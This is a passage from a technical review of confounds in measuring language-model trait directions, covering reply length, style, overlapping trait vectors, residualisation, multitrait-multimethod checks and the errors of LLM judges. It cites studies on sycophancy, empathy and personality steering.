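which is 2.0 for a reply of 20 tokens and 1.1 for a reply of 200. The shorter reply looks far more empathetic, although both open in the same way and continue in the same way.

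Limiting the number of tokens averaged does not fully remove this effect. With a 64-token limit, every longer reply in the example has a projection of about 1.3, but the projections of shorter replies still vary with length. The judge may also read text that the average leaves out, such as a warm closing line, which can then affect only the score. Limiting generation instead cuts off the ends of long replies, so they affect neither the score nor the projection.

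Averages over few tokens are also noisier, so the highest and lowest projections in a batch will tend to come from short responses. In studies that use cosine similarity instead of a dot product, longer texts can look more alike, because averaging cancels what is peculiar to each token and leaves what all tokens share. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports an exception in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Length explained 21 per cent of the variance in cosine similarity when the researchers used the final token, and less than 1 per cent when they averaged over tokens. They attribute this to CLIP's embeddings having less of a common direction.

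Reading the projection at the last prompt token avoids the averaging, but it may not entirely remove the effect of length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that a single linear probe can read the remaining length of a model's output from the residual stream. Length therefore has its own direction, and if the apathetic replies in the extraction set are short, the apathy direction can include part of it. The projection can then vary with length even at the last prompt token, if the model already represents the length of the coming reply there.

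Changing the reading position can also change the direction. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, built directions for recognising another person's experience, one part of empathy, in three models. Directions built at the last token before the response had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.20 with directions built from averages over up to 50 response tokens. A researcher who switches to that token to avoid the effect of response length may therefore be measuring something else.

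### More text gives the judge more evidence

Suppose each sentence a chatbot writes has a 5 per cent chance of containing flattery, independently of the others. A five-sentence reply then contains some flattery with probability $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$, and a twenty-sentence reply with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. A judge that gives a high score to any reply containing flattery will therefore tend to score long replies higher, even though the chatbot flatters at a constant rate. This is reasonable if the rubric is meant to measure total flattery, since a person who reads a longer reply does encounter more of it, but it is a mistake if the rubric is meant to measure the rate.

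Length probably confounds hallucination scores too, because every additional claim is another chance to be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that responses a judge model labelled as hallucinated were consistently longer, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors. On data like these, a "hallucination direction" that encoded only length could correlate strongly with hallucination scores.

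Jisun's study gives a rough estimate of how much reply length affects empathy scores. When Jisun removed the recognition direction from Gemma-2-9b's activations, replies averaged 66 words, compared with 100 when Jisun removed random directions instead. The judge, GPT-4o, scored replies 0.0067 points higher per additional word on a scale from 1 to 7, so 34 fewer words would lower the score by about 0.23 points, compared with a total fall of 0.40 points in its cognitive empathy score. Scores from a smaller classifier that reads only the first 64 tokens of a reply did not increase with length.

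Length can create a negative correlation between projections and scores. In the example with the empathetic opening, longer replies get lower projections, but a judge that finds more evidence in them gives them higher scores. Length would then lower the correlation and could hide a real relation.

A projection that rises only because sycophantic replies are longer does not track sycophancy, because it will miss a sycophantic reply of one sentence. This is true whatever caused the difference in length in the extraction data. Some researchers object to treating length as a confound. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that instructions to adopt a persona made responses systematically longer. It argues that length is a mediator, meaning that the persona causes the length and has part of its effect through it. That view is reasonable if the question is how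 personas affect a model's output, but it does not show that a projection tracks the trait.

### Measured correlations with length

No paper on trait directions seems to report how strongly its projections correlate with response length, although anyone with the responses could calculate this in minutes. The closest measurement is in a study of social bias, *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026), which examined a method for finding attention heads responsible for unfair answers. The method projects each head's contribution to the residual stream onto a reference direction, sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. Alam averaged the results over at most the first 64 response tokens, so the statistic is similar to a trait projection.

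Alam first made two maps of the heads, one contrasting unfair answers with fair ones and the other contrasting long answers with short ones regardless of fairness. The maps correlated at −0.950 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.768 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the statistic seems to measure length.

To check this, Alam kept ten selected heads fixed and asked 60 questions, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, under four prompts. Two were the original prompts, for a direct answer and for step-by-step reasoning. The new ones asked for a detailed explanation or for one short sentence, so that long unfair answers and short fair ones would also occur. Across all 220 responses that received a fairness label, the statistic still correlated with length at −0.758. Within each prompt, the pattern was quite different:

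| Prompt | Labelled responses | Correlation with length | Correlation with the "unfair" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

The prompt alone explained about 64 per cent of the variance in the statistic. Alam predicted that the heads would track length but concluded that they do not.

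Alam treats the short-sentence prompt as decisive. Those responses averaged 10 tokens, with a standard deviation of 5.6, and a narrow range of lengths weakens any correlation, so the correlation of −0.025 is not conclusive by itself. But the responses are well below the 64-token limit, so a changing mix of opening and later tokens could have its full effect on them. The limit mostly rules out that effect under the two prompts that produced long responses. The change of sign between prompts is also hard to explain by a single effect of length. The strong correlation with length under the direct-answer prompt remains a problem, but length and fairness are correlated there because naming a group takes fewer words than declining to choose.

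This result applies to bias heads and doesn't show that trait directions are free of length effects. It also leaves group names as another confound. Among the short-sentence responses, the "unfair" label matched the presence of a group name such as "men" in 59 of 60 cases, so the statistic may track unfairness or just the group names.

A correlation with length can also come from the property a researcher wants to measure. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) studied first-token confidence, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one candidate for the first token of its answer. Since this measure uses only that position, neither truncation nor averaging over tokens can affect it. Its correlation with answer length still ranged from −0.11 to −0.25 across three models and two factual question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA.

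Wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident, which could explain these correlations. Gabriel and Wang therefore calculated partial correlations, removing the linear effect of correctness from both confidence and length. On PopQA, the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shrank from −0.16 to −0.02, and the correlations for the other two models shrank to −0.03 and −0.04. With 1,000 questions per model, values this small could easily be chance. On TriviaQA, the correlation for Llama shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, and the correlation for Mistral was still −0.17. Both are too large to be chance, but each accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variance in confidence.

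The same ambiguity applies to trait projections. If a chatbot's more empathetic replies are longer, a projection that tracks empathy perfectly will also correlate with length. A raw correlation with length is therefore only a reason to look further. A better test is whether longer replies get different projections from equally empathetic shorter ones.

### One response behind two system prompts

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used the same response on both sides of the contrast to keep out differences in the model's writing. Nadaf was studying why fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can make a model behave badly in general, and also tried to predict the effect from the first gradient step.

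Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first wrote a response under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the model on this response twice, once after a prompt about a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt about a careful and helpful writer. A check confirmed that the response tokens were identical in both runs, so the response's length, vocabulary and format were also identical. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the prompts.

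Nadaf used 12 such pairs of descriptions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. For comparison, Nadaf also built style contrasts, such as formal against casual, and topic contrasts, again with 12 pairs per domain. The contrasts needed equal variety because an earlier version had used the same formal–casual pair in every domain, which by itself made the style results almost identical across domains.

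From the differences in each domain, Nadaf kept the four main directions, which span a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The overlap between two subspaces of dimension $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces when their directions are matched as closely as possible. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of this space would overlap by about 0.0008.

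The persona subspaces of the four domains overlapped with each other by 0.513 on average, so the model represents recklessness in a similar way whether the subject is medicine or code. The style subspaces overlapped by 0.801 and the topic subspaces by 0.455. The high overlap for style is to be expected, because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in every domain. These figures can't settle whether persona is just one form of a more basic style structure, because each figure compares subspaces of only one kind. Even if the persona subspaces were all identical and the style subspaces were all identical, persona and style could still be at right angles to each other.

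Containment measures what fraction of the persona structure lies inside the style structure. Nadaf combined the four domains into an eight-dimensional core for each type of contrast. The persona core overlapped with the style core by 0.182 and with the topic core by 0.097, both below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance. The overlap with style is still over a hundred times what random subspaces would give, so persona and style are related.

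This average can be misleading for a single trait direction. An overlap of 0.182 over eight dimensions means that the squared cosines add up to about 1.46. Nadaf notes that only the first one or two of the eight matched pairs of directions are appreciably aligned. No squared cosine can exceed 1, so two pairs must account for most of the total. The persona core therefore contains at least one direction that lies mostly within the style core. A trait direction that pointed the same way would largely measure style, even though most of the persona core does not.

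Using identical responses does not remove every confound, because the two system prompts still differ in wording. The activations may reflect the description of the writer rather than how the model would behave. The study also covers only one model and one kind of persona contrast, and a different set of style pairs might overlap more with the persona core.

### When style is part of the trait

Controlling for style makes sense only if the trait can vary while the style stays the same. Sycophancy can, since a dry reply can endorse a false claim as readily as a gushing one. But a rude reply rewritten in courteous language is no longer very rude, so removing style from an impoliteness direction would remove much of the trait. Researchers studying impoliteness have to decide which features of style are part of it, such as insults and contempt, and which merely accompany it, such as short sentences.

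Models may also produce style and character with some of the same components. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues traced persona vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, to individual attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same three heads in layer 20 were among the top contributors for all six traits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same was true of three heads in layer 14. Izawa and colleagues call these Style Modulation Heads because they mainly affect style, with little effect on factual content. Switching off high-contributing heads in Qwen sharply reduced trait scores but left scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stable.

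This suggests that persona vectors carry a good deal of style, but they may carry other information too. A single head can write many directions into the residual stream, so two traits can share heads without sharing a direction. Impoliteness would have been a useful case, but it was not among the six traits.

Jisun tried to separate empathy from the surface of the text by reducing a sentence embedding, a vector that summarises a text, to a single score and removing that score's linear effect from the projections. The projections still separated high-empathy texts from low-empathy ones. This is evidence that the directions encode more than the surface score, but a single number can't capture every aspect of style.

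Jisun also found that steering could raise a classifier's score for emotional empathy, but acknowledged that only human raters could tell whether steering had added empathy or emotional language. The study's six volunteers could not determine which it was. In a preliminary test with hand-written pairs of replies, they chose the warmer reply in 23 of 42 trials, which is close to chance.

In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) proposes a more general test. Loi asks whether people who find a reply typical of Claude, Anthropic's model, are recognising a character or just verbal habits. Researchers would first collect blinded ratings of how typical various replies are. They would then check whether a pattern of activations predicts the ratings of new replies better than simpler variables such as familiar vocabulary, response length and sentiment. They would also steer the model along that pattern.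 If this produced only characteristic phrases or warmth, and the effect disappeared in disagreements, technical explanations or concise answers, the pattern would control presentation rather than character. The paper is theoretical and reports no results.

The prediction test would be easy to adapt to trait directions. A researcher could predict trait scores from vocabulary, length and sentiment, then add the projection as another predictor and see whether predictions for unseen responses improve. An improvement would show that the projection contains information that the simpler variables lack, although that information could still be about topic or some unmeasured feature of style. For impoliteness, vocabulary alone might predict the scores so well that adding even a direction that tracks the trait would not improve the predictions. The test is more informative for a trait like sycophancy,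 which can appear in almost any style.

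## Traits that vary together

A direction for one trait can also pick up another trait. Calm replies are often careful, so a projection meant to measure calmness may also rise with carefulness. This is harder to deal with than a confound like length, because a researcher may want to measure both traits, and each direction can pick up the other trait.

### How one trait moves another's projection

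Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be unit trait directions for traits A and B, and let $c = v_A \cdot v_B$ be the cosine of the angle between them. If an activation $h$ moves a distance $t$ along $v_B$, its projection onto $v_A$ becomes

$$v_A \cdot (h + t\,v_B) = v_A \cdot h + c\,t .$$

If the directions for traits A and B have a cosine of 0.75, moving one unit along B raises the projection on A by 0.75, even if trait A stays the same. If the cosine is −0.75, the projection falls by 0.75.

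Suppose calmness and dependability vary independently and with equal variance across a batch of replies, and each moves the activations along its own direction. If the cosine $c$ between the two directions is 0.75 and there is no noise, dependability accounts for $c^2/(1+c^2)$, or 36 per cent, of the variance in the calmness projections. The calmness and dependability projections correlate at $2c/(1+c^2) = 0.96$, so a researcher who plotted them against each other would conclude that calm replies are nearly always dependable, although the traits are unrelated in that batch.

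One reason two extracted directions can overlap is that the model represents the traits in overlapping ways, so even a perfectly controlled contrast gives overlapping directions.

The true directions $a$ and $b$ may instead be at right angles, while the traits occur together in the model's replies. A model told only to stay calm may also write more orderly replies. The calm and agitated replies then differ in both traits, and the difference of means contains some of $b$. A modest amount of contamination can produce a large cosine. If the extracted directions are proportional to $a + 0.45\,b$ and $b + 0.45\,a$, their cosine is $0.9/1.2025 \approx 0.75$.

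The instructions may also ask for both traits, as in "stay composed and methodical". The algebra is the same as for traits that occur together, but a researcher can fix this problem by rewriting the instructions.

### Ten personality directions

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the standard persona-vector method to build ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension. Some pairs are far from orthogonal, although they describe the directions as approximately orthogonal. The cosine is +0.751 for calm and dependable, −0.714 for calm and careless, +0.635 for outgoing and careless, and +0.601 for nervous and careless.

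Feng and colleagues attribute these values to associations in the training text, where calm people tend to be reliable, and not to flaws in the directions. That is plausible, but both directions may also partly point from an unusual character back to the ordinary assistant. Without steering, the model already scored 96.1 out of 100 for calmness and 93.5 for dependability, so the positive side of both contrasts is close to its usual behaviour.

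The instructions probably also contribute, at least for opposite traits. For the trait "consistent" (preferring routine and tradition), the negative instruction is to use innovative and novel approaches. This is nearly the definition of "inventive", which has its own direction. A strong negative cosine between the consistent and inventive directions would therefore be weak evidence of how the model represents the two traits.

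To see whether the overlaps affect behaviour, Feng and colleagues steered the model with the nervous vector alone and had the judge score both nervousness and carelessness:

| Strength of nervous steering | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous score | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless score | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 18.2 |

As steering strength increased from 0 to 2, the nervous score rose by 83.8 points and the careless score by 15.4. Feng and colleagues conclude that the steering mainly affects the intended trait, since the careless score rose only 18 per cent as much as the nervous score.

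The same numbers suggest that a projection can greatly overstate how careless a model has become. If the vectors have similar lengths, nervous steering at strength 2 moves the activation $2 \times 0.601 \approx 1.2$ units along the careless direction, while careless steering at strength 1 moves it 1 unit. The nervous steering should therefore raise the careless projection more, yet it gave a careless score of only 18.2, compared with 83.8 for the careless steering. Steered activations are artificial, though, and naturally nervous replies may behave differently.

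Feng and colleagues also tested a pair with less spillover, holding outgoing steering at strength 1 and varying compassionate steering from −1 to 2. Agreeableness scores rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion scores rose from 84.2 to 86.1. On average, the effect on agreeableness was about nine times the effect on extraversion, which they regard as evidence of causal independence. But in the nervousness test, the main effect was also more than five times the side effect, even though the cosine between the two directions was 0.601. A small side effect in steering is therefore weak evidence that two directions are nearly orthogonal.

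### Sycophancy and ordinary agreement

Sometimes one behaviour is a special case of another. Sycophantic agreement is a kind of agreement, so a direction built from agreeing and disagreeing answers may capture agreement in general. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by having a user take each side of a topic in separate conversations. In one, the user thinks cats are better than dogs, and in the other, the user thinks the opposite. A model that agrees both times is probably deferring to the user.

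Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than movies, but mostly disagreed when the user preferred movies. It seems to have had a stable preference for books, which could look like sycophancy if only the first opinion were tested.

Buchan built a direction from answers about opinions, misconceptions and established facts, subtracting the average activation before agreeing answers from the average before disagreeing ones. Adding this direction should make the model less sycophantic. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement started at 93.2 per cent and fell by 88.9 per cent. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, started at 95.7 per cent and fell by 14.3 per cent, or by 20 per cent in another analysis in the paper.

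The direction therefore reduces other behavior besides sycophancy, but it reduces sycophantic agreement far more. An arbitrary disturbance would not be this selective, since the gap between the two reductions was 7.3 percentage points with a random direction and 74.6 with the real one.

The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement also differed. Buchan found the main directions of variation separately for each, and the two subspaces had a similarity of 0.153, compared with 0.317 for random splits of the same data. The activations therefore contain information that could help separate deference from honest agreement. But Buchan's direction overlapped almost equally with both subspaces, so it does not isolate that information.

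Buchan didn't design this as a test of projections, and equal overlap with two subspaces does not guarantee equal average projections. Still, the overlap suggests that a low projection, which is on the agreeing side of this direction, could mean either that the model was deferring or that the user was right. If a company used low projections to detect sycophancy in a chatbot whose users mostly say true things, most of the responses it flagged could be ones where the model agreed because the user was right.

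The effect on factual agreement also depended on the prompt. The main tests used a prompt telling the model to act as a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was 5 per cent, so there was hardly any sycophancy to reduce. Yet applying the same direction more weakly cut agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 per cent, compared with a fall of only 3 per cent under the casual prompt.

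The persona-vector recipe finds directions by instructing the model to flatter or to be candid, rather than by sorting answers by agreement. A model told to flatter will probably also agree more often, so those directions need the same check. Both-sided topics are useful for this check because, unlike most questions, they separate sycophancy from agreement.

### Evidence for trait-specific directions

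If trait directions mostly captured a few general qualities, they should change little when extracted from different material, and directions for different traits should be similar. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* tests this with far more traits than the other studies. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play fictional characters known for one end of a trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, who is known for being cunning. For each of 388 traits, they built up to five directions, each from a different pair of characters at opposite ends of the trait.

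Directions for the same trait from different character pairs had a median similarity of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for randomly chosen directions for different traits. The median similarity between a direction from one pair and the average of the other four for the same trait was 0.747. A direction for cunning therefore captures something shared across character pairs, beyond the features of a single character such as Petyr Baelish.

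The figure of 0.003 makes the directions look more distinct than they are. Each trait is a scale with two ends, such as warm and cold, and which end counts as positive is arbitrary. Positive and negative cosines therefore cancel across random pairs, even if they are large.

The study's other results allow an estimate of how much the trait directions overlap. Two components account for 59 per cent of the variance among the 385 directions used in the main analysis. The participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the directions effectively fill, is only 5.16. For directions of equal length, the average squared cosine between two random traits is roughly one divided by this ratio, or 0.19, so a typical cosine is about 0.44, positive or negative.

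The gap between 0.595 and 0.44 is much narrower than the one between 0.595 and 0.003. The first gap is probably somewhat wider than it looks, because directions built from a single pair of characters are noisier, which lowers their similarity to everything. But all five pairs answered the same scenarios under instructions with the same trait word, which could raise the similarity within a trait. The directions seem to carry trait-specific information, along with a large shared part. Random pairs of traits are also an easy comparison, since the traits a researcher is likely to confuse with warmth are close neighbours like friendliness.

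*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) also reports a shared structure. In four models, three components held between 93 and 96 per cent of the variance of its Big Five directions. Much of that would be expected even without shared structure. Five orthogonal directions of equal length vary in only four dimensions once their average is subtracted, so three components would already hold 75 per cent.

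### Residualised directions

A researcher can remove the overlap by residualising one direction on another, which means subtracting the part that lies along it, as Xenos and colleagues did with topic:

$$v_A' = v_A - c\,v_B .$$

The new direction is at right angles to $v_B$, so movement along $v_B$ no longer affects the projection. With several other traits, a least-squares regression removes them all together.

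The subtraction also removes some of the signal. With a cosine of $c = 0.75$, moving one unit along $v_A$ changes the projection onto the rescaled direction by only $\sqrt{1-c^2} = 0.66$.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, measured this drawback in steering. They divided empathy into three parts: expressing warmth or concern, showing an understanding of the person's situation, and asking about it. They built a direction for each part from human-written replies to people seeking support online, using existing labels to find replies that did or did not show that part.

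The directions for understanding and asking had cosines between −0.45 and −0.53 in three models. The cosines for warmth and understanding were between −0.25 and −0.32, and the directions for warmth and asking were nearly orthogonal. Steering toward one trait could still change the score for another when their directions were nearly orthogonal. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering toward asking raised the asking score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered the warmth score by 0.225. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions may have displaced expressions of concern.

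They then subtracted from each direction the part it shared with the other two, restored its original length, and steered Llama again. The asking direction kept 84 per cent of its effect and the understanding direction kept 50 per cent, even though the subtraction had shortened the understanding direction by less than 15 per cent. The shared part evidently affected behaviour more than its length would suggest. The warmth direction's effect rose from 0.080 to 0.105, a change too small to interpret.

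Residualising did not make the three directions orthogonal to each other. In Llama, the cosine between understanding and asking went from −0.45 to +0.45. With just two directions, residualising each against the other produces exactly this reversal. If their original cosine is $c$, each new direction is orthogonal to the other's original, but the cosine between the two new directions is $-c$.

Whether residualising is the right fix depends on why the directions overlap. If the true directions overlap and the extraction is clean, residualising removes the second trait from the projection. But if the true directions $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal and the extracted ones are proportional to $a + 0.45\,b$ and $b + 0.45\,a$, residualising the first on the second gives a direction proportional to $a - 0.45\,b$. The projection onto this direction falls when trait B rises, by as much as the original projection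 rose.

A control experiment suggests that much of the overlap in the empathy study came from the extraction data. Ha and colleagues rebuilt each Llama direction from two groups of replies with matching labels for the other two parts of empathy. For the asking direction, for instance, both groups had the same mix of warmth and understanding. The cosine between warmth and understanding went from −0.395 to −0.124, and the one between asking and understanding went from −0.406 to −0.137.

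Balancing the data also changed the three directions' effects only slightly, within sampling error. The understanding direction's effect was 0.27, compared with 0.29 for a direction from unbalanced data. The experiment covers one model and one random sample, and the cosines have no confidence intervals. Even so, balancing looks like the better first step when labels for the other traits are available. Residualising can then address any remaining overlap.

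Bhandari and colleagues instead project each of the five personality directions onto the main components they share. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their steering still separated high and low trait levels by an average of 2.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the shared part may therefore suit steering, where a strong effect matters most, but when the goal is to read a single trait, it also keeps the leakage from other traits.

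### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and correlating all the results. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix shows whether two measures agree because they measure the same trait or because they share a method.

Projections and judge scores can serve as the two methods. The table below gives the correlations for an invented batch in which calmness and dependability are independent and each has variance 1. The directions are clean but have a cosine of 0.75 with each other, and the activations have noise of variance 0.44 in every direction. Each judge score depends only on the intended trait and noise of variance 0.39.

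| | Calm projection | Dependable projection | Calm score | Dependable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm projection | 1 | | | |
| Dependable projection | 0.91 | 1 | | |
| Calm score | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1 | |
| Dependable score | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1 |

Campbell and Fiske wanted different measures of the same trait to correlate substantially, which they called convergence. The two values of 0.60 meet this requirement. They also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, as required, since those are 0.45.

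Correlations between different measures of the same trait should also exceed correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Here, calm projections correlate with calm scores at only 0.60, but with dependability projections at 0.91. Finally, the relations between traits should be similar whichever method is used. The projections make calmness and dependability look almost identical, while the scores show no relation between them. A reader who saw only the 0.60 correlation would miss both failures.

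The matrix can also show whether residualising helped. In this example, residualising leaves the correlation between calm projections and calm scores at about 0.60, because removing the interference makes up for the lost signal. The correlation between calm projections and dependable scores drops from 0.45 to zero. If the overlap had come from contaminated extraction instead, that correlation would go from about 0.29 to −0.29. This diagnosis needs a batch in which the traits vary independently and a judge whose high score for one trait does not raise its score for the other.

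Published checks tend to report only some of the correlations needed to tell traits apart. Feng and colleagues had three experts rate 200 responses and compared the experts' ratings with a judge model's scores. The two agreed well, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.94 across the ten traits. But each correlation compares ratings of the same trait, so the check cannot show whether the judge's calmness scores would agree just as well with the experts' dependability ratings.

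In the study of fictional characters, the different character pairs can count as different methods, but they are very similar. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* reports a further test that provides a better contrast. The researchers projected quoted dialogue from 256 characters, none of whom they had used for extraction, onto all 385 directions. They then compared each character's profile of projections with people's average ratings of that character. The median correlation was 0.328, and about 95 per cent of the correlations were positive.

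Quite different methods agree here, but their agreement doesn't establish that each direction is specific to its trait. The two main components roughly correspond to warmth and intellectual competence. A projection that picked up only these two qualities could reproduce the broad shape of many profiles without distinguishing friendly from forgiving. In one error, the blunt speech of Little John, Robin Hood's companion, produced projections toward cold and self-interested, although people rate him as warm.

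### Real correlations and single-trait readings

Feng and colleagues defend the overlaps mainly by arguing that they reflect real associations between traits, and there is good evidence that the overlaps are not arbitrary. The study of fictional characters compared the similarities between its 385 directions with the correlations between the same traits in millions of human ratings. The agreement across all 73,920 pairs of traits was 0.765, and it was still 0.708 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms.

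The agreement with the human pattern does not depend entirely on the characters. On the 220 traits that allowed a comparison, agreement was 0.635 when the instructions gave only the trait word and 0.775 when they also named a character. Faulty instructions alone would be unlikely to reproduce the human pattern so well.

Still, the ratings describe people's impressions of fictional characters. A match with them shows that the directions follow how people associate traits, which may differ from how traits occur together in a model's replies. For example, the nervousness and carelessness directions overlap heavily, but steering toward nervousness raised carelessness only a little.

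A projection that mixes two traits does not track either one, even if the traits usually occur together in a model's replies. It may rank typical replies well, because in those replies the second trait predicts the first fairly well. The ranking fails when one trait occurs without the other, and these may be the cases that matter most. For example, a chatbot might stop checking its work but still sound calm. If carelessness and calmness each rise by one unit, Feng and colleagues' cosine of −0.714 implies that the careless projection rises by only 0.29. A nervous chatbot that checks everything twice would get a rise of 0.60 even though it is not careless.

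When someone monitors several traits of a fine-tuned model, a change in one trait can raise several projections. A one-unit rise in carelessness alone should raise the careless projection by 1 and the nervous projection by 0.60, while a one-unit rise in nervousness alone should raise the nervous projection by 1 and the careless projection by 0.60. Comparing the two projections can distinguish these cases, but someone who looks only at the careless projection can't tell which trait caused a rise of 0.60.

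## Bias in the judge model's trait scores

A trait score is a judge model's rating, which can be wrong. Random errors in the ratings make a direction look worse than it is. But if the same feature of a reply both misleads the judge and shifts the projection, the resulting errors make the direction look better than it is.

### Random and shared errors

Suppose a batch of replies varies in empathy, $T$, and in flowery language, $G$. The two are independent and each has variance 1. The direction is contaminated, so the projection is $s = T + G$. Three possible judges would give these results:

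| Judge's score | Correlation with the projection | Correlation between two ratings of the same replies |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ (perfect) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| $T + e$, where $e$ is random with variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $T + G$ (swayed by flowery language) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The noisy judge and the swayed judge are equally inaccurate, since each adds an error of variance 1 to the true empathy. The noisy judge's random error lowers the correlation with the projection from 0.71 to 0.50, while the swayed judge's error, which the projection shares, raises it to 1. A judge that marked down flowery language by the same amount, with a score of $T - G$, would reduce the correlation to zero.

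The attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, describes the effect of random error:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{error-free}}\,\sqrt{R_s R_J} .$$

Here $R_s$ and $R_J$ are the reliabilities of the projection and the score. A reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same replies. The projection of a fixed reply has no measurement noise, so $R_s = 1$, and the noisy judge has $R_J = 0.5$. The formula gives $0.71 \times \sqrt{0.5} = 0.50$, as in the table. Averaging four ratings per reply would raise $R_J$ to 0.8 and the correlation to 0.63. Averaging would not reduce the swayed judge's error, which is the same in every rating of a given reply.

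Researchers can also invert the formula, dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_s R_J}$ to estimate the correlation a noise-free judge would have given. For a judge that is both noisy and biased, with a score of $T + G + e$, the observed correlation is 0.82 and the corrected one is 1.00. The correction removes the effect of the noise but not of the bias, so the result is higher than the 0.71 that a judge with neither would have given.

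### Severity and halo in essay scoring

The most thorough measurements of judge error come from schoolwork. In the August 2026 preprint *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli had 12 judge models from four providers score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. Each judge scored each of its essays at least three times, and Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

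The judges differed most in severity. Their average scores for the same Brazilian essays were up to 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000, yet the correlations between each of the 12 judges' scores and the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A uniformly harsh judge doesn't change a correlation, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

A judge's severity becomes a confound when different judges score different parts of a batch. This can happen by accident if the judge model changes version partway through scoring. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. If a team scored its sycophantic-prompt replies before such an update and its candid-prompt replies afterwards, the update would widen the gap between the two groups' scores. Scoring a fixed set of 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually have caught four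 of the five version changes that Sunkavalli tested.

Halo, in which a rater's general impression raises several separate ratings together, is more likely to create a false correlation. For example, a judge model may score a pleasant reply too high on both empathy and dependability. Trait directions share a few broad components, one of them close to warmth, so the reply's pleasantness could easily affect the projection as well.

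Sunkavalli measured halo on the five competencies in the Brazilian rubric. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so ratings can correlate without halo. He therefore fitted a model of each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each competency's difficulty, and correlated the residuals. The correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

The audit is not evidence that judge models have more halo than trained people, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. In the pre-registered comparison, the judges seemed to have more halo than trained raters of the English essays, whose average halo was 0.148, but the essays, languages and rubrics differed. In a follow-up, the judges rated two sets of the English essays on the same qualities as the human raters, and showed less halo than they did. The median judge's halo was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37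 on the second, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The human values were much higher than before only because the statistical model now included the judges' ratings.

In these tests, each judge rated all the competencies in a single call. When six of the cheaper judges rated each competency in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Trait studies often score traits separately already. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), for example, has GPT-5 Mini score replies with a prompt that covers only the target trait. The lower figure is therefore more relevant, although essay competencies are too unlike personality traits for either figure to apply directly. Separate calls also can't remove halo entirely, because the judge reads the same pleasant reply each time.

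*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied attributes that are closer to traits. It had 21 judge models compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as empathy and specificity, with a separate call for each. After excluding two judges that depended heavily on the order of the responses, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9 per cent of attribute comparisons when they preferred the same response overall, and on 85.9 per cent when they preferred different ones. Halo would produce a gap like this, because each judge would rate the response it preferred higher on every good quality. The gap could also arise because response pairs that divide the judges are harder to compare.

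### Wording, repetition and clustered scores

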